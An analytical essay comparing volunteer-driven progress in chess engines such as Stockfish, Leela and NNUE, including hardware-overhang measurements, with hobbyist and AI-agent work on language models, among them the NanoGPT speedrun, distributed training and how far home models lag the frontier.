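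Fishtest uses two methods to reduce this number. It plays every opening twice with the colours reversed and counts the pair as one result. If an opening strongly favours White, two equal engines will each win once, and the pair correctly shows no difference. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of the project's measurements, includes an 8,000-game match in which counting by pairs halves the variance. That would cut the 163,000 games to about 87,000.

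Fishtest also decides when to stop a test as results come in, rather than fixing the number of games in advance. It calculates how much more likely the results would be if the change gave the target gain than if it gave none. It accepts the change for the next stage when this ratio passes about 19 to 1, and rejects it when the ratio passes 19 to 1 the other way. A good change would need about 42,000 games on average, half as many as in a test of fixed length. A very bad one fails much sooner, which saves a lot of time because there are so many bad ideas.

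Fishtest tests for gains smaller than 2 Elo points. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that Fishtest sets its targets in "normalized Elo", which divides the difference in score by the spread of the results. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives the bounds for the quick games as 0 and 2. With the openings in the 8,000-game match, 2 normalized points equal about 1 ordinary point. Testing a change of exactly that size would take around 160,000 games on average, or nearly two months on one processor core at half a minute per game.

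A change that passes in quick games, with 10 seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move, must pass again in games six times as long. A worthless change has at most a 1 in 400 chance of passing both. Someone then reviews the code, and Stockfish's *Creating my first test* warns that passing the tests doesn't guarantee acceptance. To pass, changes that simplify the code only have to avoid making the engine noticeably weaker. Fishtest also runs statistical checks for volunteers' machines whose results look abnormal.

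Kernel changes go through the same process if they add much code. According to the project's measurements, making Stockfish 1% faster adds about 2.1 Elo points in the quick games and 1.4 in the longer ones, so a speed-up raises playing strength just as other improvements do.

This process lets strangers contribute without a reputation or a job in the field. Maintainers who doubt an idea can check the test result, and contributors without expensive hardware can use other people's machines. Volunteers who write kernels for llama.cpp can measure speed in minutes, but they have no equally easy way to test whether a change to the model's arithmetic made its answers worse.

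### From AlphaZero to a network for ordinary processors

In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaZero. It started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself on 5,000 of Google's own AI chips. A large neural network estimated which moves looked promising and who was likely to win. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, but it was much better at choosing which positions to search.

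AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish 8 and drew the rest, a lead of 100 Elo points. Stockfish's supporters objected that DeepMind had given their engine little memory and a fixed minute per move. DeepMind then played a longer match under fairer conditions and reported in 2018 that AlphaZero had won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. DeepMind published the method but not the program or the weights.

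Gary Linscott, the author of Fishtest, started Leela Chess Zero in early 2018 to reproduce DeepMind's result, using volunteers' graphics cards to play the training games. Leela won the TCEC title in May 2019, 17 months after DeepMind's announcement, and *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* (2020) reports a win in another major event. Volunteers without a laboratory needed about a year and a half to turn a published description into the strongest engine available to the public. They probably wouldn't have tried that approach so soon if DeepMind hadn't shown that it worked.

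Stockfish improved over the same period without any neural network. According to its January 2020 announcement, Stockfish 11 was 150 rating points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero. Unlike Stockfish, Leela needed a graphics card to play at its best.

NNUE combines a neural network with Stockfish's kind of search, on an ordinary processor. The name stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", with the letters reversed. Yu Nasu devised it in 2018 for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. The network scores a position from simple inputs. In the first version that Stockfish used, each input represents one combination of the king's square, another piece's type and colour, and that piece's square:

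64 king squares × 10 kinds of piece × 64 squares = 40,960 inputs

At most 30 inputs are on at once, because a chessboard starts with 30 pieces besides the kings. Each input has a column of 256 weights, and the first layer adds up the columns of the inputs that are on. Computing the full sum takes up to 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions. An ordinary move changes only one piece's square, so the engine updates the sum by subtracting one column and adding another, which takes 512 additions and subtractions. It keeps one sum for each side's king and recomputes it from scratch only when that king moves. The remaining layers are tiny. The weights are 8-bit and 16-bit integers, so the same vector instructions that llama.cpp's kernels use can process many of them at once.

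When Stockfish's developers switched off this updating in a 2023 version, the engine's speed fell from 1.29 million to 0.70 million nodes a second, which made it about 68 points weaker.

Shogi programmers had used Stockfish's search code for years. *Stockfish NNUE* (2020), a guide by Motohiro Isozaki, who develops a leading shogi engine called YaneuraOu, says they had given almost nothing back. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish NNUE*, Hisayori Noda built NNUE into Stockfish 10 in 2019 as a proof of concept and partly as a gift in return. Isozaki predicted that it would add around 100 rating points.

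Stockfish adopted the NNUE neural network on August 6, 2020. In a 60,000-game test, the version with the network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, which is 63.0% of the points, or a gain of 92.8 Elo. The announcement credits 15 contributors from several communities, most by user name only. Chess for All Ages' *Stockfish NNUE = +90 Elo* (2020), a blog post from that month, described NNUE as shaping up to be the most important advance since AlphaZero and Leela.

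Houdart's doubts about mass testing were partly justified. In very fast games, Stockfish's developers measured a gain of 207 to 242 points, depending on the openings, over the four years of mostly small changes from version 7 to version 11. Version 12, the first release with NNUE, added another 174 to 217 points in eight months. One idea from outside had added nearly as much as four years of the work Houdart dismissed. But that work had already been enough for Stockfish to overtake Houdini, which won only 2 games and lost 20 in the TCEC final of 2018.

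Stockfish's developers have since trained their networks on Leela's evaluations as well, so much of what the volunteers learned with graphics cards now helps anyone with a laptop. They trained the networks of Stockfish 18 on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. For Stockfish 19, they had a strong Leela network rescore hundreds of billions of positions and adopted quantization-aware training, the method Google uses for its Gemma models. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026), a page of test results, dates Stockfish 19 to September 5, 2026.

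### Who leads now?

Stockfish beat Reckless 59 to 41 in the TCEC final, which ran from January to April 2026, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The score implies a lead of about 63 Elo points, though with 100 games that estimate could be off by as much as 55 points either way.

Its opponent, Reckless, is a new engine by Arseniy Surkov and two co-authors that first applied to enter TCEC in August 2024 and finished 22nd in its first event. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* reports that it came second in the qualifying league with 34 points, one behind Stockfish and three ahead of Leela. A small new team can now reach a final in under two years, presumably because so many of the best ideas are public. Torch, an engine from the company Chess.com, scored 27 in its first season, so money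 has not been enough to beat the volunteers.

The history of chess engine ratings suggests that volunteers mostly continued a trend that companies and lone programmers had begun, though it doesn't prove whether volunteers made engines improve faster than companies would have. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the best rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list for each year from 1984 to 2018 and found a steady rise, with no single jump worth ten years of progress. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth four years, and it came when the testers moved to faster computers and the commercial engine Rybka 3 appeared. There was no comparable jump in the years when Stockfish took the lead. This evidence is weak because the ratings combine better software with faster hardware and end before NNUE. The volunteers also made their work free, which a commercial firm would have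 had little reason to do.

### A 2016 engine at 1990s speeds

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov using 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) examines how much of that hardware a better program would have needed. A hardware overhang exists when existing computers could do far more with better software.

Hippke used Stockfish 8, a strong engine from 2016 with no neural network. It played 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older engines, which linked its results to known ratings. Hippke slowed it by limiting how many nodes it could search, kept memory constant, and used old benchmarks to match each speed to a processor and a year.

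Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 at full speed and about 3,000 at the speed of a Pentium II, an ordinary desktop processor from 1997. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level, 2,850, at 68 million instructions a second, slightly fewer than the 70 million that a 100 MHz Intel 486 from 1994 can run. With this software, a desktop computer could have beaten the world champion three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke estimated that the overhang was slightly more than ten years at its largest, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing.

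A year later Hippke repeated the experiment in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* and published the details. This time Hippke took the speeds from benchmarks of Stockfish itself, which are a better guide than instructions per second. Hippke started from a rating of 3,302 for Stockfish 8 with 17.5 million nodes per move, then repeatedly halved the nodes and had each version play the next. The table shows every second step, so each row has a quarter of the nodes of the row above.

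| Nodes per move | Elo | Points lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3,302 | – |
| 4,369,000 | 3,268 | 34 |
| 1,092,000 | 3,205 | 63 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 175 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 228 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 363 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 536 |

Chess engines lose more playing strength with each successive cut in computing power. Losing three quarters of its computing power barely weakens an engine that has plenty, but severely weakens a slow one.

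The second version dates Kasparov's level to 1997 hardware, three years later than the first. Home engines of the time reached it in about 2006, so the gap is still roughly ten years. But the exact year isn't reliable. In one of Hippke's benchmarks, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 searches 6,200 nodes a second. At the starting point's 22.5 seconds per move, it would search about 140,000 nodes, enough for a rating of nearly 2,980 on Hippke's scale, which would already make it stronger than Kasparov. Hippke says the matching of speeds to years could be off by a factor of a few, which could easily account for the difference.

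### Fifty times, or more than a thousand?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose questions had prompted the second version, drew a less impressive conclusion about software progress from the same tests. He compared Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship. Modern software would have let a team win that event with about one-fiftieth of the computing Fritz used. Running the old software on modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000. By this measure, hardware contributed several times more than software, even though investment in chess software had grown much faster.

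Hippke's and Christiano's results are closer than they look. Hippke mostly counts how many years earlier a given level of play could have arrived, while Christiano compares how much software and hardware each contributed. A 50-fold saving is between five and six halvings of the computing needed. If the price of computing halved every eighteen months to two years, two decades of software work did about as much for a 1995 champion as 8 to 11 years of cheaper hardware, which is close to Hippke's ten.

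The remaining difference, between 50 times and Hippke's 100 to 1,000, comes largely from the level of play. Fritz on a 1995 computer was weaker than Kasparov. Hippke found that the gap between old and new software narrows on very slow machines, where no program can search deeply enough to play well. Christiano noted that a comparison with Deep Blue would give a software factor much larger than 50.

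Christiano also pointed out that software looks far more important if the goal is the level of play in 2015, because nobody could have run the old engines fast enough to reach it. Later tests on modern machines support this.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing to play equally well. Over the same eight years, a good desktop processor became only 8 times as fast at running Stockfish, so software contributed five doublings and hardware three. Hippke also tried giving an old engine, Rebel 6, modern speed, but it lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish, which made the gap impossible to measure.

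The most extreme result comes from a test discussed in the forum thread *The future of computer chess* (2025). Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from June 2005, lost heavily to an April 2020 version of Stockfish, from before NNUE, even though Fruit had 1,000 times as long to think on the same modern hardware. The thread gives few details of the match, so it is weaker evidence than Hippke's tests.

Stockfish's developers compare versions 14 and 17, from 2021 and 2024, in the same way. In quick games, version 14 needs about 6 times as much time as version 17 to play equally well. In games six times longer, they put the factor at 16. But the longer games they list give version 14 at most 8 times as much time, and version 17 still comes out ahead, so the 16 must be an extrapolation.

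| Comparison | Conditions | Computing saved by newer software | Years for software to halve the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz (1995) and Stockfish 8 (2016) | Level of a 1995 champion | 50 times | 3.7 |
| Fruit 2.1 (2005) and Stockfish (2020) | Modern hardware | Over 1,000 times | Under 1.5 |
| Stockfish 3 (2013) and 13 (2021) | Fast games, modern hardware | 32 times | 1.6 |
| Stockfish 14 (2021) and 17 (2024) | Quick games | 6 times | 1.2 |
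| Stockfish 14 (2021) and 17 (2024) | Longer games | About 16 times | 0.8 |

The more computing an engine has, the more the newer software saves, partly because extra computing adds less strength at higher levels. In Hippke's table, quadrupling the computing adds 536 points at 4,300 nodes per move but only 34 points at 4.4 million. Matching even a modest software improvement therefore takes many times more hardware at 4.4 million nodes, but very little extra at 4,300.

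The 1990s comparisons are the right ones for estimating the earliest date at which a cheap machine could have reached a fixed level, such as the world champion's. They suggest that better software cut the computing power needed by a factor of 50 to 1,000 over about two decades. The later comparisons are better for estimating how strong the best engines would have been with old software. Neither set shows whether the same would hold for language models.

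### How far to trust these measurements

Stockfish 8 is convenient for these tests because it has no neural network. Hippke found that Leela loses much more strength on slow machines, particularly without a graphics card. On a 200 MHz Pentium, Leela reached about 3,000 points, and Stockfish 8 reached the same level with about half the computing. Some old computers couldn't run a large network at all.

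NNUE is far smaller than Leela's networks, but the weights of its first layer alone would have been a problem in 1997:

40,960 inputs × 256 weights × 2 bytes = 21 MB

A typical home computer then had 16 to 32 MB of memory. Its processor could work on at most 8 bytes at a time, a quarter of what AVX2 allows. The developers describe Stockfish 18 as stronger than any human even on older or low-end hardware, but that probably doesn't include a Pentium. The experiments therefore show how much of the software progress up to 2016 would have helped a 1990s computer, but not how much of the progress since 2020 would.

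Developers also tune engines for the machines they have. Replying to a question about the second experiment, Hippke explained that nobody tries to make Stockfish good at 50,000 nodes per move, because most Fishtest games allow a few million and championships allow many more. Hippke acknowledged that programmers could probably make it stronger at that speed with some effort, so the tests may understate the overhang. They may also overstate it, because the old machines had less memory than the tests allowed, though memory seems to matter less than speed. In one-minute games, shrinking the table of positions already searched from 64 MB to 1 MB weakened Stockfish 15.1 by only 48 points.

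Ratings from games between versions of the same engine are less trustworthy. Stockfish 13 is 631 points above Stockfish 3 in the project's own matches, but only 379 points above it on an independent list that includes many other engines. This is likely because two versions evaluate most positions similarly, so the newer one finds nearly everything the older one does and a little more, and can repeatedly exploit the difference. That advantage probably helps less against other engines, which have different weaknesses. The announcement of Stockfish 19 gives a gain of up to 44 points over version 18, which would probably be smaller on an independent list.

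The choice of openings also affects the rating gap. In the longer games, Stockfish 17 beat version 14 by 164 points when the games started from unbalanced positions, which produce fewer draws, and by 72 from balanced ones, with the same thinking time in both tests. The amount of extra time the older version needs to match the newer one depends less on the openings. In the quick games, version 14 needed about 6.6 times as much time with unbalanced openings and 5.4 times as much with balanced ones, according to the developers' figures.

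Engine ratings are also hard to compare with human ratings. They come from games between engines, so 2,850 on an engine list may not mean the same as Kasparov's 2,850. Even the human scale drifts. FIDE compressed its ratings in March 2024, after an analysis of real results showed that they no longer followed the rating formula.

Software and hardware progress are also harder to separate than they look. One participant in the forum thread argued that most of the apparent progress in software happened because faster machines and more memory made new methods possible. Another, writing as syzygy, replied that the 2020 Stockfish would run well on a 2005 computer and easily beat every engine of that time. If that is right, 2005 hardware was fast enough, but nobody had written the program. But syzygy agreed that hardware had helped people write it, because developers needed the internet and enough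 computers to play very large numbers of fast games.

That applies even to Stockfish 8. Christiano chose it over later versions to exclude the computing used to train a neural network. By 2016, Stockfish's developers had spent more than three years using games played on Fishtest to decide which code to keep. Someone with the same ideas and a single 1997 computer could have run Stockfish 8, but would have needed centuries to do the testing that produced it.

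## Does the chess record carry over to language models?

Volunteers did so well at improving chess engines partly because the task suited them. Anyone can test a change to an engine cheaply, and the score over thousands of games shows fairly clearly whether the change helped. Gains of a rating point or two add up, so even small improvements are useful. The games don't depend on one another, so thousands of home computers can each play a few.

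Some work on language models offers conditions like these. Writing the software that runs models comes close, as does training a small model if someone pays for the chips. Training a frontier model doesn't, because home computers can't do it.

### Speed is easy to test, quality is not

People who write kernels for llama.cpp can measure speed and memory use in minutes. They rarely need donated computers, because someone who writes code for an unusual graphics card normally owns the card.

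It is much harder to tell whether a change makes a model's answers worse. Suppose a new quantization format might cost half a percentage point on GSM8K, the school mathematics test on which Kurt's unquantized Llama model scored about 77%. The result of one question has a standard deviation of √(0.77 × 0.23) = 0.42. To measure the score to within half a point either way,

1.96 × 0.42 ÷ √N = 0.005, so N ≈ 27,000 questions

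That would take a home computer 45 hours at 300 tokens an answer and 50 tokens a second. But GSM8K has only 1,319 test questions. A chess engine can always play another game, while somebody has to write each new mathematics problem and check its answer. Asking both versions the same questions reduces the noise, as Fishtest's paired games do, but a half-point difference would usually still be too small to detect.

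A mathematics score also covers only one part of quality. People who design formats mostly rely on perplexity, which they can measure with only a sample of text, but users care about how good the answers are.

Small speed gains in language model inference add up only until they reach the limit set by memory bandwidth, whereas no similar limit is apparent for Stockfish.

### Training over the internet

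Leela's volunteers played training games on their own graphics cards, and a central machine used the games to train the network. Most of the computing needed to build a large language model goes into the training itself, which is harder to divide among separate computers. The chips normally have to combine their corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, those corrections take up 20 GB. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would need more than two hours to send them, while a step in a data centre takes seconds.

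In 2023 Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a way around this in which each machine trains alone for many steps before the machines combine their results. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used it in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights. The machines combined their results every 100 steps and sent one byte per weight instead of four, which cut the traffic about 400-fold. But each participant still needed a server with eight H100s, which few hobbyists have. Nous Research, the open-source group behind YaRN, began training a 40-billion-weight model over its own network in May 2025. In March 2026 Templar, a project that pays its contributors in cryptocurrency, published Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights.

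Hobbyists can also rent chips and train a model alone. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes doing this in the evenings, first on an RTX 5090 and then for 43 hours on eight rented B200s. The model scored 0.384 on CORE, an average of 22 tests, compared with 0.257 for OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

A rough formula shows how far these efforts are from the laboratories. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, so

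operations ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

| Model | Date | How trained | Active weights | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| little-lm (Vergnes) | September 2026 | One person, rented chips | 3.8 billion | 65 billion | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
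| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Laboratory | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

Training over the internet has grown quickly but is still far from the frontier. Covenant-72B took about a seventh of the computing that DeepSeek-V3 had used more than a year earlier, and DeepSeek-V3 was known for being cheap to train for its time. Kimi K3 has 39 times as many weights as Covenant-72B. Most of the people who supply the chips for training over the internet are not hobbyists in the ordinary sense.

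The work is easier to divide when the model already exists. INTELLECT-2, from May 2025, started from an open Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. Contributors' machines wrote trial answers to problems, and a central cluster used the graded answers to adjust the weights. This is close to how Leela's volunteers worked, because each answer is independent of the others. The finished model was only slightly better than Alibaba's.

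### The NanoGPT speedrun

Small-scale training falls between the two cases, and it has a public contest with a long record. Contestants in Keller Jordan's NanoGPT speedrun try to train a model of about 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, as fast as possible on one server with eight H100s. The run ends when the model's loss on unseen web text reaches 3.28, which corresponds to a perplexity of e^3.28, or about 27.

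| Date | Record | Times faster than the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15 |
| About October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19 |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds | 31 |
| October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68 |
| October 28, 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 403 |

Testing an idea is cheap. In a January note reproduced in Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy puts three hours on such a server at about $73, so a run of 2 minutes 20 seconds costs less than a dollar. Results vary from run to run, so contestants have to repeat a run enough times to show that their result is unlikely to be luck. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* uses a rule close to the contest's own, which requires eight runs with an average loss below 3.27859. A method that only just reached 3.28 on average would pass about one time in a thousand.

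As at Fishtest, most of the steps are small. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the records, and most entries since January 2025 cut training time by less than 2%. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied the first 77 records, which came from 36 contributors. It found that ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, substantially adapted ideas 3.0 times, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6 times. Multiplied together, these roughly give the 31-fold gain up to March 2026. Much of the early progress was catching up with published research, but a third of the later records contained a new idea. Dynamic YaRN, which came in 2025, adapts the method that began with bloc97's Reddit post.

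*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* also treats the contest largely as catching up. It spreads the roughly 30-fold gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which works out to 1.6-fold a year, close to its author's earlier estimate from published algorithms. That rate is more useful for forecasting than 31-fold in two years.

The person who set many of the 2025 records had a similar view. In *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, this person reports having looked at language models for only six months, in free time outside a job unrelated to AI. The contest's timer provided the steady feedback that researchers usually get from colleagues. When a reader objected that publishing such work speeds up AI development, the record-setter replied that the laboratories were probably well ahead, and compared the concern to worrying that a school chemistry class would lead to nuclear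 weapons.

The latest record shows a weakness of the contest. Herman Brunborg noticed that the server's ordinary processors were mostly idle and used them to build a table from 37 billion tokens of training text. For each short run of tokens, the table lists the tokens that most often came next. The model receives these tokens as extra input and learns how much weight to give them. This cut the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, a bigger proportional gain than all the other records since January 2025 combined.

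NNUE was a similar leap for Stockfish, and it achieved the project's whole aim of making the engine better at chess. It's less clear how useful the hints are outside the contest. Some passages in the test text are famous quotations that appear a few times in the table, and the hints cut the loss on these from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2. But Brunborg says most of the gain comes from more ordinary phrases. A large model trained for months already knows most common phrases, so it would probably gain much less. Jordan has also said that some of the contest's methods are unlikely to work at larger sizes.

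### A hobby contest's method in frontier models

Muon, which Jordan introduced in the contest's third record in 2024, did work at larger sizes. It is an optimizer, a rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. For each table of weights, training produces a table of proposed changes, which is a sum of separate directions. Normally a few directions are much stronger than the rest. Muon makes their strengths roughly equal, so the weak directions also affect what the model learns.

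Working out the directions exactly would be slow on a graphics card. Muon instead scales the table so that no strength is above 1, then repeatedly applies a formula that needs only matrix multiplication. In the version that Prime Intellect used as a baseline, each pass turns a strength s into

2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵

A strength of 1 stays at 1. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.20, then 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and, after five passes, 1.00.

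AI laboratories adopted Muon within a year. Moonshot reported in February 2025 that, with two modifications, Muon needed about half as much computing as the standard optimizer. Moonshot then used Muon to train Kimi K2, its trillion-weight model. METR also lists GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as trained with Muon, and classes Muon as a breakthrough, the highest of its four grades. Jordan joined OpenAI in late 2024.

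Muon was only partly a hobbyist's invention, because two MIT researchers had already suggested using the repeated formula for this step. But Jordan's contest showed that it worked, on a public test that anyone could repeat. The 2025 record-setter was probably right that most speedrun tricks make no difference to the frontier. Muon is one exception among 77 records, and it probably matters more than the rest combined.

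### Can AI agents do the hobbyists' work?

The conditions that favour volunteers also favour AI agents, since a program can run a test thousands of times if it takes little compute and gives a clear result. In June 2025 the best models still struggled to reproduce known speedrun records, even with detailed hints. By March 2026 four official records credited an AI agent alongside a person. Two of these records improved kernels. Another agent discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings for months. On Brunborg's list, each of the four records cut the time by 0.5% to 1.3%. METR rated none of them as deep, but said the same of most recent human records.

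Another track of the contest allows changes only to the optimizer and its settings, and scores entries by the number of training steps they need to reach a target loss. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reports results on this track from agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which made about 10,000 runs over two weeks. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record. The 14,000 hours of chip time would have cost over $40,000 at the price Karpathy paid for H100s.

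The agents needed people's ideas to reach that result. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Much of the winning method came from changes that contestants posted publicly while the agents were running. Staff also stepped in about 100 times. At one point the human record moved ahead and the agents had to catch up.

In August Prime Intellect cut the agents off from the internet. It gave 18 models a baseline of 3,290 steps, when the best human claim was 2,600, and let the most promising runs continue for several days. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in 8.7 days, which is

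(3,290 − 2,726) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600) = 82% of the gap

Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%. No model found a fundamentally new method, and the models may have learned about some of the existing methods in training. Fable's run used about 1,700 hours of chip time, or roughly $5,000 at the same price, not counting the cost of the model itself. A company could easily afford that, but few hobbyists could.

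Reports of AI successes need some caution because, as METR (2026) points out, they are hard to compare with the human effort involved, and people mostly report what worked. For example, Wang (2026) praised a system from the company Recursive for cutting the main speedrun record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June, but the second figure isn't on Brunborg's list. However, controlled tests now point the same way as the success stories. In November 2026, METR reported that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization tasks.

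llama.cpp has had AI-written kernels since early 2025. In January of that year Xuan-Son Nguyen, the Hugging Face engineer who had started as a student volunteer, submitted kernels that roughly doubled the program's speed in web browsers. Nguyen said that DeepSeek's R1 model had written 99% of the code, and that the human part was writing tests and prompts.

A year later, that contribution would have broken the project's rules, because by early 2026 its contributor guide banned pull requests written wholly or mostly by AI and allowed AI tools only as an aid. Anyone can now produce a plausible kernel in minutes, but a maintainer still has to read it and look after it for years. The core team, which said in November that it uses language models itself, presumably trusts its own members to check what the models write. The rule saves maintainers time, but it also removes the easiest way for an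 unskilled newcomer to help.

Some hobbyists object for a different reason. *Born Against, or why hobby programming communities are aggressively against LLM usage*, a blog post prompted by an online discussion among chess-engine developers, argues that many of these programmers mainly want to master a difficult subject and see a working program as a bonus, so letting a model write the code defeats the purpose. The post says the same of people who write emulators, operating systems and programming languages for fun.

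This has already broken up one community. Volunteers used to spend years reconstructing the source code of old video games. The test is as clear as in chess, because a program can automatically compare the rebuilt game with the original. By the autumn of 2026, AI could do most of that work. In October, decomp.dev, a site where volunteers tracked their progress, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side, according to 404 Media. Reconstructions are appearing faster than ever despite the hobbyists' departure.

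The volunteers' past record is therefore becoming a worse guide to how fast this software will improve. In 2023 a new chip or model design got good code when one of a few capable people took an interest in it. For kernels, and for much of the support for new models, getting good code now depends more on whether there is a reliable test and who will pay for the computing. Forecasts based on how fast volunteers worked probably underestimate the speed of progress on those tasks. They may be more accurate for new ideas, because agents still draw heavily on what people publish, and for quantization quality, which is as hard for an agent to measure as for a person.

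Open-weight models can also power agents of this kind. One of them, Kimi K3, closed 52% of the gap in Prime Intellect's August test, nearly as much as Opus 5, though it runs far too slowly on hobbyists' own computers for such work.

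## How long before a home computer matches the frontier?

An open-weight model such as Kimi K3 can be only a few months behind the frontier (the best models available at the time) and still be too large to run on an ordinary computer. Models that fit on a home computer are further behind, with estimates ranging from about six months to more than three years. The estimates differ mostly because people mean different things by matching the frontier.

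### One gaming card against the best models

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared two groups of models. One was the best open models that fit in the memory of a single gaming card, up to 28 billion weights for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090. The other was the best models of any size. For each of four tests, the researchers fitted a straight line to each group's best scores over time and averaged the distance between the lines in months. In effect,

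lag = gap in score ÷ points the frontier gains per month

| Test | What it measures | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score from many tests | 6.3 |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 |

Individual models in Epoch AI's data follow this pattern. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 47% on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro in February 2024. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, which fits on an RTX 5090, got the same scores 6.6 months later.

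The first three lags are not fully independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes the other two tests. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

LM Arena rates models on an Elo scale, as in chess. The frontier gained about 80 points a year, so a lag of 12.4 months is a gap of about 83 points, and users would prefer the frontier model's answer about 62% of the time. But models with equal LM Arena ratings can differ widely in ability. Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's o3-mini both scored 1,363, although Gemma got 43% on GPQA, a science test, and o3-mini got 77%, so users evidently liked Gemma's answers for reasons other than its knowledge of science.

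Epoch AI allowed for a conversation of only 8,000 tokens, which makes the lag look too short, though on GPQA this mattered less than one might expect. A model small enough for a gaming card first passed 60% in January 2025, and one with only 7.8 billion weights did so in March. Epoch AI also left out offloading and formats below 4 bits, which it thinks would shorten the lag modestly.

The trend lines are a poor guide to the future. On LM Arena, home models were gaining 125 points a year and frontier models 80, so an 83-point gap would close in under two years. Counting from the middle of the data, models running on a gaming card would have matched the frontier in about mid-2026. That can't have happened, because even the largest open models were still behind in December.

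Epoch AI doesn't seem to have repeated the estimate. *Open-weight models*, its list of work on the subject, shows nothing newer about home hardware up to the end of October 2026, but its scores for 2026 models allow a rough update. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number. A table from May 2026 gives 144.9 for the hosted version of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a model released that February that is small enough for an RTX 5090. OpenAI's o3 had scored higher, at 147.3, in April 2025, so the lag was at least ten months. Qwen's score has a margin of error from 141 to 151, and at the top of that range it would match GPT-5, which was less than seven months older.

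### Why other estimates say two years

In July 2026 a chart from the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA put the lag at 37 months for GPT-3-class models, 17 for GPT-3.5 and 24 for GPT-4, an average of a little over two years. The chart is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's study, but the two measure different things, so it isn't necessarily wrong.

Judging by its intervals, the chart seems to measure the time from the arrival of a famous new generation of models to the release of a home model that seems about as good. Meta released Llama 2 37 months after GPT-3, which dates from mid-2020. Llama 3, whose smallest version has 8 billion weights, came 17 months after ChatGPT appeared with GPT-3.5 in November 2022. Alibaba and Google released QwQ-32B and Gemma 3 27B 24 months after GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

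That lengthens the lag in two ways. Famous generations are the biggest jumps, which take rivals longest to match, whereas a trend line also counts the small improvements in between. The forum also requires more than a matching test score to put a model in the same "class". In Epoch AI's data, Gemma 2 27B beat a June 2023 version of GPT-4 on both GPQA (36% to 31%) and LM Arena (1,286 to 1,275) in June 2024. That was 15 months after GPT-4's launch, nine months sooner than on the forum's chart.

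The GPT-3 figure also comes from a time when few people were trying to make models for home use, and it may be a little too long. Willison's *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro* reports Meta's claim that its 13-billion-weight LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. People were running that model on laptops in March 2023, 33 months after GPT-3 appeared. Without GPT-3, the forum's average falls to about 20 months.

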